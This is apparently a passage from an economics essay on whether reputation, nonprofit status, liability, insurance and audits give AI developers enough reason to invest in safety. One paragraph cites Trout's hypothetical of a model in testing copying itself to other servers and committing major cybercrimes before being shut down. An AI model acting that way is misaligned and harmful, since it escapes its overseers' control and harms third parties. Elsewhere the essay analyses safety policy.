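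This band is thin. It includes only founders who value a dollar in the next period at more than 50 cents but less than 51.2 cents. It also exists only because Vlassopoulos limits founders to two choices, their best quality and the one-off quality. A for-profit founder with m = 32.7 and β = 0.505 cannot credibly promise the best quality, 33.7, but could credibly promise 33.2. That would yield about 516 a period, compared with 273 from running a nonprofit at its best quality. If founders could choose intermediate qualities, this founder would stay for-profit and the band would disappear.

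Below 0.5, in the third result, reputation fails under both legal forms and Glaeser and Shleifer's one-off analysis applies again.

Vlassopoulos's third result is also starker than it needs to be, and it somewhat understates the case for reputation. At m = 10, a for-profit founder can keep a promise of quality q if β is at least (q − 1)/20. Quality 9 requires a β of only 0.4, and quality 3 requires 0.1. As founders become less patient, the quality they can credibly promise falls gradually from 11 toward 1.

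### Why higher profits help

In the one-off model, high profits made founders avoid the nonprofit form. Vlassopoulos finds that they can also make a for-profit more trustworthy. Suppose z rises from 50 to 60 at m = 20. An honest for-profit founder gains the full 10, but one who cheats and comes back as a nonprofit gains only 5, because profit is worth half as much there. L rises from 194.5 to 199.5, and the necessary β falls from 0.507 to 0.501. (A founder's stronger personal concern for quality has the opposite effect in this range.)

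The effect is tiny, and at m = 10 there is none. Profit keeps sellers honest only to the extent that they would lose it by cheating, and at m = 10 a founder caught cheating stays for-profit and keeps the extra 10 like everyone else.

Klein and Leffler's buyers are harsher because they leave altogether. If the bank left at m = 10 and the founder got nothing afterward, L would be 77.5 and β would have to reach only 0.39. If z then doubled to 100, the threshold would fall to 0.28. High profits therefore matter much more when customers leave than when they only insist on a lower price.

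According to thezvi, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or roughly $1.8 billion in adjusted operating profit. OpenAI lost money on a similar measure. It may still have a great deal to protect, because the incentive to protect a reputation depends on the profit that owners expect later. Klein and Leffler note that a growing company needs a smaller price premium to deter it from cheating than a company with steady sales does, because its future business is large compared with what it could gain by cheating today.

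Future sales work as a bond only if the company survives to make them. Anthropic was far from running out of cash in mid-2026, with about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments.

### What the buyers have to do

The buyer in Vlassopoulos's model sees the quality after each sale. This assumption fits carelessness that a software firm notices in the coding model it uses, but not work that customers never see. Shapiro gives a product's safety features as an example of something that may stay hidden even after purchase.

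Honesty is more expensive to secure when buyers are slow to discover cheating. For the 60-million-dollar model at 10% interest, the necessary extra is 4 million dollars if buyers find out after one year, about 13 million after three years, and about 24 million after five, because the developer can save 40 million each year until they notice.

The same delay lowers the discount factor β, which was a comfortable 0.73 in the earlier calculation. If a lapse takes two years to come to light, β falls to 0.53, still just enough for the best quality at m = 10. If it takes three years, β falls to 0.38, and the best quality that the developer can credibly promise drops from 11 to about 8.7. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concludes more generally that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards good quality with a lag. Reputation works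 even less well if discovery depends on chance as well as time.

Buyers also have to tell one another what they saw. Vlassopoulos points out that only the seller needs to stay in business for long. A startup that uses a model for one project can rely on the developer's reputation if later customers will hear how the project went. But if the customers who react to a lapse account for only half of the developer's business, L in the example falls from 50 to 25 and β has to be at least 0.67. If they account for only a tenth, β has to be at least 0.91.

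Buyers lose nothing by punishing the developer in this model. After a lapse, they expect poor quality and pay only what it is worth to them. But they also have no reason to keep punishing, because the founder always charges as much as they are willing to pay. They are no better off paying 130 for quality 11 than paying 30 for quality 1, so a founder who apologized convincingly might get the old price back.

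If customers forgive too quickly, the founder can lose the incentive to be honest. In the example, a founder forgiven after one period gains 50 now and loses 50 later, so anyone who prefers money sooner will cheat. To deter cheating, β must be at least 0.62 if customers hold out for two periods and 0.54 if they hold out for three. Three periods of distrust therefore deter cheating almost as well as permanent distrust.

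Customers may also blame the wrong company. Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident involving any leading developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know whose product failed, because otherwise each seller bears only part of the loss from its own cheating. If a scandal at one developer makes customers trust all of them less, the careless developer escapes some of the punishment and careful developers gain less from being careful.

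### No last sale, and no guarantee of a good start

Reputation fails if everyone knows when the last sale will be. In the last period the seller has no future business to lose and will cheat, so buyers pay only for poor quality. That leaves the seller nothing to protect in the period before, so it cheats then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period back to the first sale. Klein and Leffler note that this requires a date that buyers know in advance. If the seller might close in any given year but nobody knows which, reputation can still work. Vlassopoulos adds that a long but finite series of sales can give similar results in a suitably modified version of the game.

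A developer that retires an AI model still has future sales to protect, because it goes on to sell the next one. The developer's own expectations about AI could matter more. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as making "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, the core of its business plan. If a developer came to believe that self-improving AI would soon put it so far ahead that customers had nowhere else to go, the threat of losing them would no longer restrain it, even if the customers did not foresee that lead.

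Patience also doesn't guarantee that a good reputation will form. Suppose the bank expects quality 1 whatever the founder does, and always pays 30. The founder's best response is to deliver quality 1 forever, which makes the bank's expectation correct. This is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone. Vlassopoulos acknowledges that the repeated game has more than one equilibrium and concentrates on the best one for the founder, arguing that people could plausibly settle on it because it is efficient.

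That is reasonable for a developer with a long record, whose customers already have grounds to expect good work. It is less convincing for hidden safety work, whose quality customers have never been able to see clearly. A developer could try to raise their expectations by doing good work at a low price for a while, as Shapiro's newcomers do, but this works only if customers can eventually tell that the work was good.

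### What free entry would change

In Vlassopoulos's model, the founder picks the legal form that pays best. Vlassopoulos also briefly considers what would happen if new companies could enter freely and competed until each had barely enough reason to stay honest. The form that needs less patience would then drive out the other. At m = 10, a for-profit needs patience (β) of 0.5 and a nonprofit 0.617, so for-profits would take the market. At m = 20, a for-profit needs 0.507 and a nonprofit 0.5, so nonprofits would take it. The dividing line is m = 16.3, as in Glaeser and Shleifer's one-off model. Competition could therefore restore the nonprofit's advantage among customers who care a lot about hidden quality.

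But the nonprofit's edge at m = 20 is very small, and entry into advanced AI is far from free. A newcomer needs billions of dollars for computing power, which a nonprofit would find especially hard to raise. The leading developers may well face competition from free models, though. Kahn notes that several Chinese companies already give away powerful coding models, and he expects customers to become less willing to pay extra as the performance gap narrows. If prices fell close to cost, for-profit and nonprofit developers alike would have little future profit left to protect.

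## When results reveal little about effort: customer sanctions under both forms

The buyer in Vlassopoulos's model sees the quality of each purchase before paying again, so customers never punish an honest seller. In *Non-Profit Status and Relational Sanctions*, Choi (2015) asked what happens when customers see only results, which depend partly on luck.

In each period the buyer pays a price, and the seller then decides whether to take care, which the buyer cannot observe. Care usually produces a good result, but a careful seller still gets a bad one with probability e (the error rate), and a careless seller gets a good one with the same probability. The buyer sees the result but cannot prove it in court. If the two traded only once, the seller would not take care, and the buyer, knowing this, would not buy.

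Repeated sales make care possible if the buyer stops buying for a time after every bad result. Refusing to buy is reasonable during the boycott because the buyer expects careless work, and a seller with nothing to gain from care would be careless. Afterward the buyer trusts the seller again.

Choi calls these sanctions "relational" rather than "reputational" because his buyers know what kind of seller they face. They know that the threat of a boycott made the seller careful, so any bad result must have been bad luck. They still have to stop buying after a bad result, because a seller who could always blame bad luck would have no reason to take care.

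### What bad luck costs under each form

Suppose care costs a developer 10 million dollars a year and leaves an honest profit of 40 million. Skimping raises the year's profit to 50 million, but it also raises the chance of a bad result from e to 1 − e, an increase of 1 − 2e. A boycott therefore has to cost the developer at least 10/(1 − 2e) to cancel the gain. The careful developer still suffers that boycott after a share e of its years, which reduces the value of its business as much as a steady yearly charge of

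10e/(1 − 2e)

Choi assumes, as Glaeser and Shleifer did in explaining gifts, that a nonprofit founder's perks lose value as they grow. One reason he adds is that larger perks are more likely to draw a challenge from prosecutors or the tax authorities. Let each dollar of profit be worth 80 cents to the founder up to 40 million and 20 cents beyond. Honest profit is then worth 32, and the 10 saved by skimping is worth only 2. A much milder boycott is enough to deter the founder, and the yearly charge falls to

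2e/(1 − 2e)

The table shows what each founder ends up with, in millions of dollars a year, and how long the boycotts must last if a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. It holds the price fixed, although in Choi's model buyers also pay less as results become noisier.

| Error rate | For-profit: return | For-profit: boycott | Nonprofit: return | Nonprofit: boycott |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | none | 32 | none |
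| 10% | 38.75 | 4 months | 31.75 | 1 month |
| 33.3% | 30 | 13 months | 30 | under 3 months |
| 40% | 20 | 37 months | 28 | under 5 months |

The founder does better with a for-profit when the error rate is below one-third, and with a nonprofit when it is above. A selfish founder always chooses the for-profit when there is no noise, which agrees with Vlassopoulos.

In Choi's model, the for-profit and nonprofit founders both take care whenever they trade, so customers can expect the same quality from either. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the nonprofit delivers higher quality, but only if its founder cares about quality. Choi's founders can be entirely selfish, because the threat of lost sales makes them take care. The legal form determines how severe that threat has to be.

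One bad year in three is a lot for a careful company, but the threshold depends on how perks lose value to the founder as they grow. If each dollar of perks were worth 95 cents to the founder only up to $40 million, instead of $80 million, the nonprofit form would do better at error rates of one-sixth or higher. Choi concludes that regulators should focus more on large perks than on small ones, because a founder would gain the large ones by skimping.

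### Thin margins, taxes and better information

Choi also finds that thin profit margins favor the nonprofit. Sanctions work by taking profit away, and a for-profit needs more profit at stake because it gains more from skimping. If competition halves the honest profit to 20, and perks now also start to lose value at 20, the dividing line falls from one-third to one-quarter.

This result holds only if perks lose value at the level of profit the company actually makes. If each dollar of perks is still worth 80 cents up to 40, skimping raises profit only from 20 to 30, and the extra 10 is worth 8 to the nonprofit founder. The for-profit is then better at every error rate at which either form can make money. Choi rules this case out by assuming that each additional dollar of perks is worth less than the one before. For a developer that barely breaks even, the nonprofit form would have an advantage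 only if even modest perks were strictly limited.

A tax can reduce the gain from skimping as much as nonprofit form does. If the government took 80% of any profit above 40 and nothing below, a for-profit founder would gain only 2 by skimping. At an error rate of one-third, that founder would end up with 38, compared with 30 under either form without the tax. A flat tax would not help, because it reduces the reward for honesty as much as the reward for skimping. The cap that OpenAI put on investors' returns in 2019 resembled the steep tax for profits near the cap. Neither the steep tax nor the cap restrains a developer that spends all its savings on growth and reports a loss.

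More information helps the for-profit too. Suppose customers get a second signal of care, independent of the first and just as noisy, and boycott only when both are bad. At an error rate of one-third, the for-profit's yearly charge drops from 10 to 3.3, and its founder again does better than the nonprofit's founder. Lawsuits could provide such a signal. In Baker and Choi's *Reputation and Litigation* (2013), customers who sue over poor quality also produce information that later customers can use to punish the firm.

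Choi acknowledges that buyers need to know a lot to choose the right length of boycott, and that scattered buyers may struggle to coordinate. His results are therefore best read as an upper limit on what such sanctions could achieve. A bank that has built its software around a model may also prefer a discount to a boycott. Choi notes that well-designed price cuts would waste nothing, because the buyer gains what the seller loses. Society would then always do better with for-profits, although a founder who loses as much from a price cut as from a boycott would still choose the nonprofit above one-third.

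### Lapses that rarely come to light

Choi's customers get a result every period, but much AI safety work produces none that they can see.

Suppose a developer skimps this year and the lapse comes to light with probability p. If it does, the developer loses L in every later year, and if it does not, the developer keeps the gain B and loses nothing. The earlier calculation put the cost of certain punishment at βL/(1 − β). The expected cost is p times that, so honesty pays if

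B ≤ pβL/(1 − β)

or, rearranged,

β ≥ B/(B + pL)

The condition is the same whether a developer skimps once or every year until someone catches it, because a developer that keeps skimping faces the same gamble each year.

In the bank example at m = 10, B and L were equal. β then has to be at least 0.5 if every lapse is detected, and at least 0.95 if only 5% are. With a 10% interest rate and a 10% chance each year that the company fails, β is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, so the detection rate has to reach 22% a year. If the chance of failure is 20% a year, the detection rate has to reach 37.5%.

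Like impatience, weak detection lowers the best promise customers can believe. The table shows that promise for the for-profit founder in the bank example.

| Chance that a lapse comes to light | β needed for quality 11 | Best credible quality at β = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 11 |
| 22% | 0.82 | 11 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.9 |

At a 1% detection rate, the for-profit's reputation supports quality slightly below 2, the level the same founder would deliver as a nonprofit in a one-off sale.

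Legal form also changes how likely detection must be to keep a founder honest. Consider the developer with an honest profit of 40 and a saving of 10 from skimping, whose customers leave forever if they discover a lapse. At β = 0.82, the for-profit founder is honest if the chance of detection is at least 5.6%. For the nonprofit founder, who gains 2 by skimping and stands to lose 32 a year, a 1.4% chance is enough.

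Some lapses stay discoverable for years, for instance because a former employee kept the records. If B equals L and a single lapse has a 5% chance of surfacing in each later year, skimping once becomes slightly unprofitable at β = 0.82, but skimping every year remains profitable. A developer with one lapse to hide may lose its reputation anyway, so a second lapse puts less at risk than the first did.

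Detection also does little if the punishment falls on someone other than the developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies, such as travel agencies, that build customer-service chatbots on a developer's AI. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the agency's reputation suffers, and the developer loses nothing directly. The agencies can pay the developer for extra safety training or do some themselves. If only half the damage reached the developer through lower sales to such companies, the detection rate needed would double from 22% to 44%.

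### Disasters too rare to learn from

Customers could wait for a disaster and then punish the developer, but disasters depend partly on luck. For example, a careful developer might have a disaster in 1% of years and a careless one in 3%.

A bank that at first thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless learns little from a good record. A careful developer has a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and a careless one has a 74% chance. After ten years without a disaster, the bank should be 55% sure that the developer is careful. Even after fifty such years, it should be less than 75% sure.

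The threat of losing customers is also too weak to stop a for-profit developer from skimping, even if customers would leave forever after a single disaster. With an honest profit of 40 million dollars and β = 0.82, the developer's future business is worth at most 180 million. Skimping raises the yearly chance of losing that business by two percentage points, which costs 3.6 million on average, but it saves 10 million.

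The nonprofit founder in the same position would take care, because skimping gains that founder only 2 million, while the added risk to future perks costs roughly 2.8 million. This is the best case for combining nonprofit status with customer sanctions, since neither alone would be enough to make a selfish founder take care. But the result depends on customers permanently abandoning a developer over what may have been bad luck, and on large perks being nearly worthless to the founder.

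Smaller failures happen more often than serious ones, and customers could react to those instead, provided the same carelessness causes both. A developer that expects this might fix the visible faults first and leave the rare dangers alone.

### Reputations that wear out

In Choi's model, buyers know what motivates the seller, but AI customers may be unsure whether a developer would be careful even if it cost the company money. Economists model this uncertainty by supposing that a few sellers are committed to good work whatever the profit, and that buyers can't tell them from ordinary sellers. An ordinary seller then gains by imitating the committed ones. Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992 that a seller that is patient enough can earn almost as much this way as it could by binding itself to good behavior.

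Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that such a reputation cannot last when results are noisy. Once buyers are nearly convinced that a seller is committed, they attribute a single bad result to luck and hardly change their minds. The seller can then reduce its effort with almost no harm to its reputation. Each reduction is too small to notice, but over many periods the results get worse and buyers learn that the seller was never committed.

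This is consistent with the earlier result, which concerns the average returns a seller expects at the start. A developer could benefit from imitating a committed one for years before the imitation breaks down. Quality does not have to collapse afterward, because buyers can still use sanctions. In the paper's main example, noise then costs the seller e/(1 − 2e) dollars for every dollar spent on care, the same as in Choi's model.

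Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation can last only if something keeps renewing buyers' doubts about the seller. In several models, those doubts return because the seller's type can change from time to time. A new chief executive or a stock market listing might renew doubts among an AI developer's customers, giving them reason to watch its results closely again.

A company's incentive to invest in quality also depends on the kind of news customers receive. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2010) models quality as something that depends on past investment and lasts for a while, and reputation as the market's belief that quality is high. If customers learn mainly from good news, such as a successful drug trial, companies work hardest when their reputation is poor and ease off once it is good. If customers learn from breakdowns, a respected company keeps investing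 because it has the most to lose, while one with a bad reputation stops.

This result assumes that only poor products fail. Under that assumption, it seems encouraging for developers that customers already trust, because safety failures are bad news. If good products sometimes fail too, customers will excuse an occasional failure, so a company with an excellent reputation has reason to reduce its effort, much as in Cripps and colleagues' model.

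Breakdowns also have to be frequent enough. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn give a condition without which no company invests in quality at all:

λμ(1 − c)/[r(r + λ + μ)] > c

Here c is the cost of investing as a share of what a good product earns, and r is the interest rate. λ is the rate at which old quality becomes obsolete, and μ is the yearly rate at which a poor product breaks down. Suppose c is 20%, quality lasts about a year on average, and r is 20% once it includes the risk that the company fails. Then if poor products break down less often than about once every 16 years, even a perfect reputation gives the company too little reason to maintain quality.

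### Users who stop checking

So far the detection rate has been fixed, but it also depends on how often customers check. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as checking less often and simulate users and developers who copy whichever strategies do best.

Some users adopt the product without ever checking and some never adopt it. Others check every round and stop using an unsafe product after the first round. A fourth group checks until it sees three safe rounds in a row, then checks a quarter of the time. In the main simulations, a developer earns 4 per round from each user, safety costs it 0.5, and the penalty for unsafe work is only 0.1. The game lasts ten rounds.

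An unsafe product earns a developer 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, compared with 3.5 for a safe one. But the unsafe product earns only 0.39 a round on average from a user who checks and leaves. With these payoffs, the safe product is more profitable even if only 12% of users check and the rest adopt blindly.

Each check has a cost to the user, so once developers are safe, users who skip checking do slightly better. Others copy them, fewer users check, and unsafe work becomes profitable again. When the cost is low, enough users keep checking for developers to stay safe. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rises and falls in cycles. At a cost of 1, users mostly stop checking, developers exploit this, and users then abandon the product.

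More developers remain safe in a variant where users learn from their own experience, because some users keep trying different strategies. With enough of this experimentation, 56% of developers remain safe even at a cost of 2.

Penalties larger than the cost of safety keep developers building safe products even if every user adopts them blindly. With smaller penalties, users can widely adopt unsafe products, but only if those products still leave them better off than using none. Much neglect of AI safety work meets that condition, because it may never harm the customer who pays for the model.

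Journalists could do some of the checking for everyone. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) finds that media coverage can keep developers acting safely even if the reports are imperfect and users pay a lot for them. Coverage fails if good reporting costs too much or if reports are too often wrong. It also becomes less effective once it succeeds, because users who find every product safe stop needing the reports and adopt whatever comes out.

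In both models, users can detect unsafe products more easily than they could when safety work is hidden. A user in *Trust or Check?* who checks always finds out whether the product is safe, and Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out incidents that users can only partly see. Their developers are also either safe or unsafe for all ten rounds, so none earns trust and then reduces its safety work.

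## The case that neither is enough: harm to outsiders and the need for outside checks

In the models so far, customers punish a developer for doing worse work than they wanted. But customers care little about some safety work. A bank will pay for a model that keeps the bank's own data private. It has less reason to pay for guarding the model's weights, even if a thief could use a stolen copy to cause external harm, such as an attack on hospitals abroad.

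In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Reputation can often make up for what customers don't know about a product's safety when they are the victims, but it helps much less when the victims are third parties. In one of Trout's examples, which involves no customers, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

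### Safety that buyers do not value

For work that protects only strangers, buyers' willingness to pay for hidden quality (m) is zero. In the bank example, with b = 1 and δ = 0.5, the bank then pays 50 regardless of the quality it expects. A for-profit founder delivers quality 1 and ends up with 47.5, while a nonprofit founder delivers quality 2 and ends up with 23. A founder comparing these payoffs would not choose the nonprofit form, even though it still doubles the quality.

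Reputation doesn't help here, because a bank that doesn't value the work has no reason to pay less when it learns that the developer skipped it. The developer loses nothing from punishment (L = 0), so it gains by skimping even if it is very patient. If the founder is also indifferent to strangers (b = 0), neither legal form delivers any quality of this kind. But if each unit of quality spared strangers harm worth 20, the best level for everyone together would be at least 20.

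The gap is smaller in practice because the same work often protects both customers and strangers. Trout points out that a company whose models stopped making things up would win a lot of business, so competition gives companies a reason to fund that research. They can't depend on a similar advantage from preventing rare catastrophes.

Developers do sometimes pay to protect strangers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Few customers would have noticed if those safeguards had been missing. The companies may have acted out of conviction, which b measures, or out of fear of a scandal or new laws.

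### A company can lose only what it is worth

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could remove a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. Doing so is worth up to $100 billion to society, 1% of the damage. It is worth at most $10 billion to the developer's owners, because the most money they can lose is the value of their shares. They would turn the measure down if it cost $30 billion, even though it would be worth far more than that to society. If the disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, the measure would be worth up to $1 trillion to society and still at most $10 billion to the owners.

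Neither angry customers nor a court can take more than the company has. Even the $10 billion figure is right only if people would trace the disaster to the right developer. With only an even chance of that, the measure would be worth $5 billion to the owners.

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Trout had earlier treated this as the main problem with AI developers and was surprised to conclude that it is not. But Trout asked only whether they could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet and Microsoft easily could, several startups could not, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion. OpenAI's much higher valuation in late 2026 strengthens Trout's conclusion for a $20 billion claim, but the conclusion does not extend to a $10 trillion disaster,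 where the damage would be ten times the entire value of a $1 trillion company.

Owners may not even spend the full $10 billion. Trout notes that a struggling company can fail because of an accident or because its business does badly, and that it takes less care to avoid accidents if the business risk is more pressing. If the safety measure delayed a release and raised the chance of commercial failure by two percentage points, the delay alone would cost the owners $20 billion.

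A nonprofit board that considered only its mission could count the full $100 billion, but it might not do so unless someone made it. Roberto Tallarita, writing in 2024 about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, points out that usually only state attorneys general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, and that their offices are too busy to do so often. He argues that a promise to put the mission first is credible only if outsiders have both the power and a strong incentive to enforce it.

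### A reputation that rivals share

A disaster would also cost the developer's rivals money, as Anthropic has warned its investors. Suppose a scandal would destroy $100 billion of value, spread evenly over five developers. The one responsible would lose only $20 billion, so it would not spend $30 billion to prevent the scandal, even though prevention would leave the five better off overall. Careless companies can therefore benefit from the industry's good reputation while careful ones spend the money to maintain it. Safety research has a similar problem, because rivals can often copy the results without sharing the cost.

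The American nuclear industry faced this problem after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when public anger fell on every plant owner. Trout recounts that the owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and founded a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers. The insurer now accepts only members of the institute. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself, but it also depended on federal regulators who could revoke a plant's license. An outside insurer already covered the plants before the accident, so insurance alone had not been enough. AI developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is far from playing the same role.

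Mistakes would remain a problem even if every developer cared only about the public. Suppose five developers each decide separately whether a dangerous kind of model is safe to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one releases it is then 23%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and neither legal form nor reputation removes it. Shared information or an outside review before release could reduce it.

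### What racing does to the weight on the future

A race lowers the discount factor (β), because a developer may soon fall too far behind to recover. If a race raises the yearly chance of failure from 10% to 40%, β in the earlier example falls from 0.82 to 0.55, and the detection rate needed to keep the developer honest rises from 22% to 83%. Racing can also increase the gain from cheating (B), because the time saved by skipping tests is worth more.

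Developers that are behind may face the most pressure to develop unsafely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who trailed their opponent chose unsafe development more often. That result came from an exploratory analysis, and the players risked losses only to themselves.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that care only about profit. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, which advances at a fixed pace, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Because neither wants the disaster, both may slow down without a government forcing them to. This restraint is easier to sustain if the companies are patient, if safety knowledge advances quickly and if the danger is great.

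But the pace that suits the two companies may not suit anyone else. Suppose their profits grow by 6% a year if both race and by 3% if both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. If racing adds a constant yearly risk of disaster, the model implies that both companies do better by racing as long as that risk is below 3%, the growth they would give up by slowing down. Below that level, even a binding agreement between them would not slow them down, because they don't count other people's losses. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that companies would find restraint easier if they took social losses into account.

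Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common speed limit could help. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs cross this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

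These figures illustrate a scenario and are not predictions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the race so that the labs would choose that speed. The contest for first place explains 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over two methods of calculation. The rest arises because each lab ignores the danger it adds for its rivals. Gan's common limit is the one that is best for the labs, because the calculation leaves out losses to everyone else.

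More competitors can make this worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, companies race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect that reaching it will leave them worse off.

Competition can also delay releases. In the model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a big advantage from releasing first can make both companies release too early. But if testing before release reveals little and the companies' systems share the same flaws, each may prefer to wait and see what happens to the other's product. They can then release later than would be best for the two of them together.

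### Why the price might include outsiders after all

Business customers can have reason to care about harm to outsiders, because outsiders can sue them. Copyright owners, for example, take no part in the sale of an AI model, but they can sue a company over what it publishes with the model's help. The threat of such lawsuits made customers want developers to deal with this harm, and Trout cites promises by Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe to protect business customers against these claims.

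In the bank example, suppose each unit of quality spares strangers harm worth 20, and the law makes the bank pay for half of any harm. Each unit now saves the bank 10, so m rises from 0 to 10. If the bank can see the quality after each purchase and the developer is patient enough, the for-profit's quality rises from 1 to 11. The liability rule produces this increase without anyone inspecting the developer, though quality is still below 20.

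Insurance can have a similar effect. Developers practically need general liability and cyber insurance to sell to large companies, according to Trout, and several insurers have begun covering AI errors. If insurers charge less to cover a safer model, buyers have a reason to prefer it even if they know nothing about AI safety. Trout sees little need for governments to force this market to grow, because customers already want the cover and insurers already supply it.

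The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payout for any single claim. If a policy does not cover a disaster, a customer cannot lower its premium by choosing a developer that prevents that disaster.

Business customers can also harm outsiders. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of having AI do work is falling much faster than the cost of having people check it. A company that lets AI agents work unchecked keeps the savings, while part of the risk falls on others. A bank that does this may not want to pay for a more careful model, because, like the developer, it saves money by leaving some of the risk to others.

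The argument depends on the assumption that reliable checking will continue to require scarce human time. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can take over the job, because an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the model it checks. They also expect that, as AI takes over junior jobs, fewer people will learn how to check such work. Their remedies include making companies liable for rare disasters and treating verification tools as a public good.

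### What each remedy changes

In the condition for honesty, B ≤ pβL/(1 − β), the chance of detection (p) multiplies the loss from being caught (L), so catching more lapses does no good if a developer loses nothing when caught. When lapses endanger only people who aren't customers, customers may do nothing, so someone else has to punish the developer.

| Remedy | What it raises | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
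| Liability of the developer | L | The company's value |
| Liability of business customers | m | Victims must be able to trace the harm |
| Compulsory insurance | p, and L through higher premiums | About $20 billion of cover |
| Independent audits | p | What auditors can see and understand |
| Incident reports | p | Mostly lapses that have led to an incident |
| Embedded assessors | p | Redactions and delays |

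**Liability.** Making the developer pay for all the harm may sound like the obvious rule, but it could make the company too cautious, because much of the benefit of its product goes to customers. Choi and colleagues show that a single company will choose the right time to release if

uncompensated harm / liability = customers' benefit / profit

If customers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, the company should pay for a quarter of the harm. For a $10 trillion disaster, that is $2.5 trillion, far more than a $1 trillion company could pay. When companies compete, liability also doesn't remove the advantage of being first. Choi and colleagues therefore think direct regulation may be necessary to prevent premature releases.

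Insurance by itself weakens the incentive to be careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. It helps only if the insurer's inspections and conditions more than make up for this. If a disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year and would do $10 trillion of damage, $20 billion of cover would cost about $200 million a year before the insurer's expenses. A developer that removed the risk would save that premium, while society's expected gain would be $100 billion a year.

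Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from what insurers demand before providing cover. Trout proposes that a few major developers be required to insure against catastrophes through one specialized insurer, which they would ideally own together. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it owns alone. The insurer could inspect the developers, set standards and pay for safety research without caring which of them wins the race.

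Trout also warns that if courts hold developers only to the industry's usual standard of care, a monopoly insurer under this proposal could save money by keeping that standard low. Strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful, would remove this incentive. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits can help even if a developer is honest, because the developer may not understand all the risks of its own systems. Brundage and colleagues point out that pre-release tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes have found problems that developers then fixed.

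How auditors are paid also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that can invest in good detection or do almost nothing. If they are paid only for catching unsafe companies, they lose their income and their reason to keep investing once good detection frightens companies into behaving well. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss unsafe work that they should have caught. This requires a government that can discover what the regulators missed.

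California requires large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A skipped test that has not yet led to an incident may never appear in such a report. California's whistleblower protections could expose some of those lapses.

New York caps fines at $1 million for a first violation. That fine would not deter a developer that saves $10 million by skimping on safety and whose customers do not care, even if the state caught every lapse. A $50 million penalty would deter it if the state caught more than one in five.

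In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

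These assessors can see work that customers never see, so they could raise p considerably. A delay offsets some of that gain, because with β at 0.82, a punishment that arrives a year later deters about 18% less. Redactions could matter more if they hide how serious a lapse was, because customers and regulators would not know how strongly to react.

### Checks that leave the race alone

None of these remedies directly limits speed. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Gan describes it as a commitment to safety controls and audits, without penalties or any limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, such audits can reduce risk by improving safety work, but they do not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. Even if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power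 on safety, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

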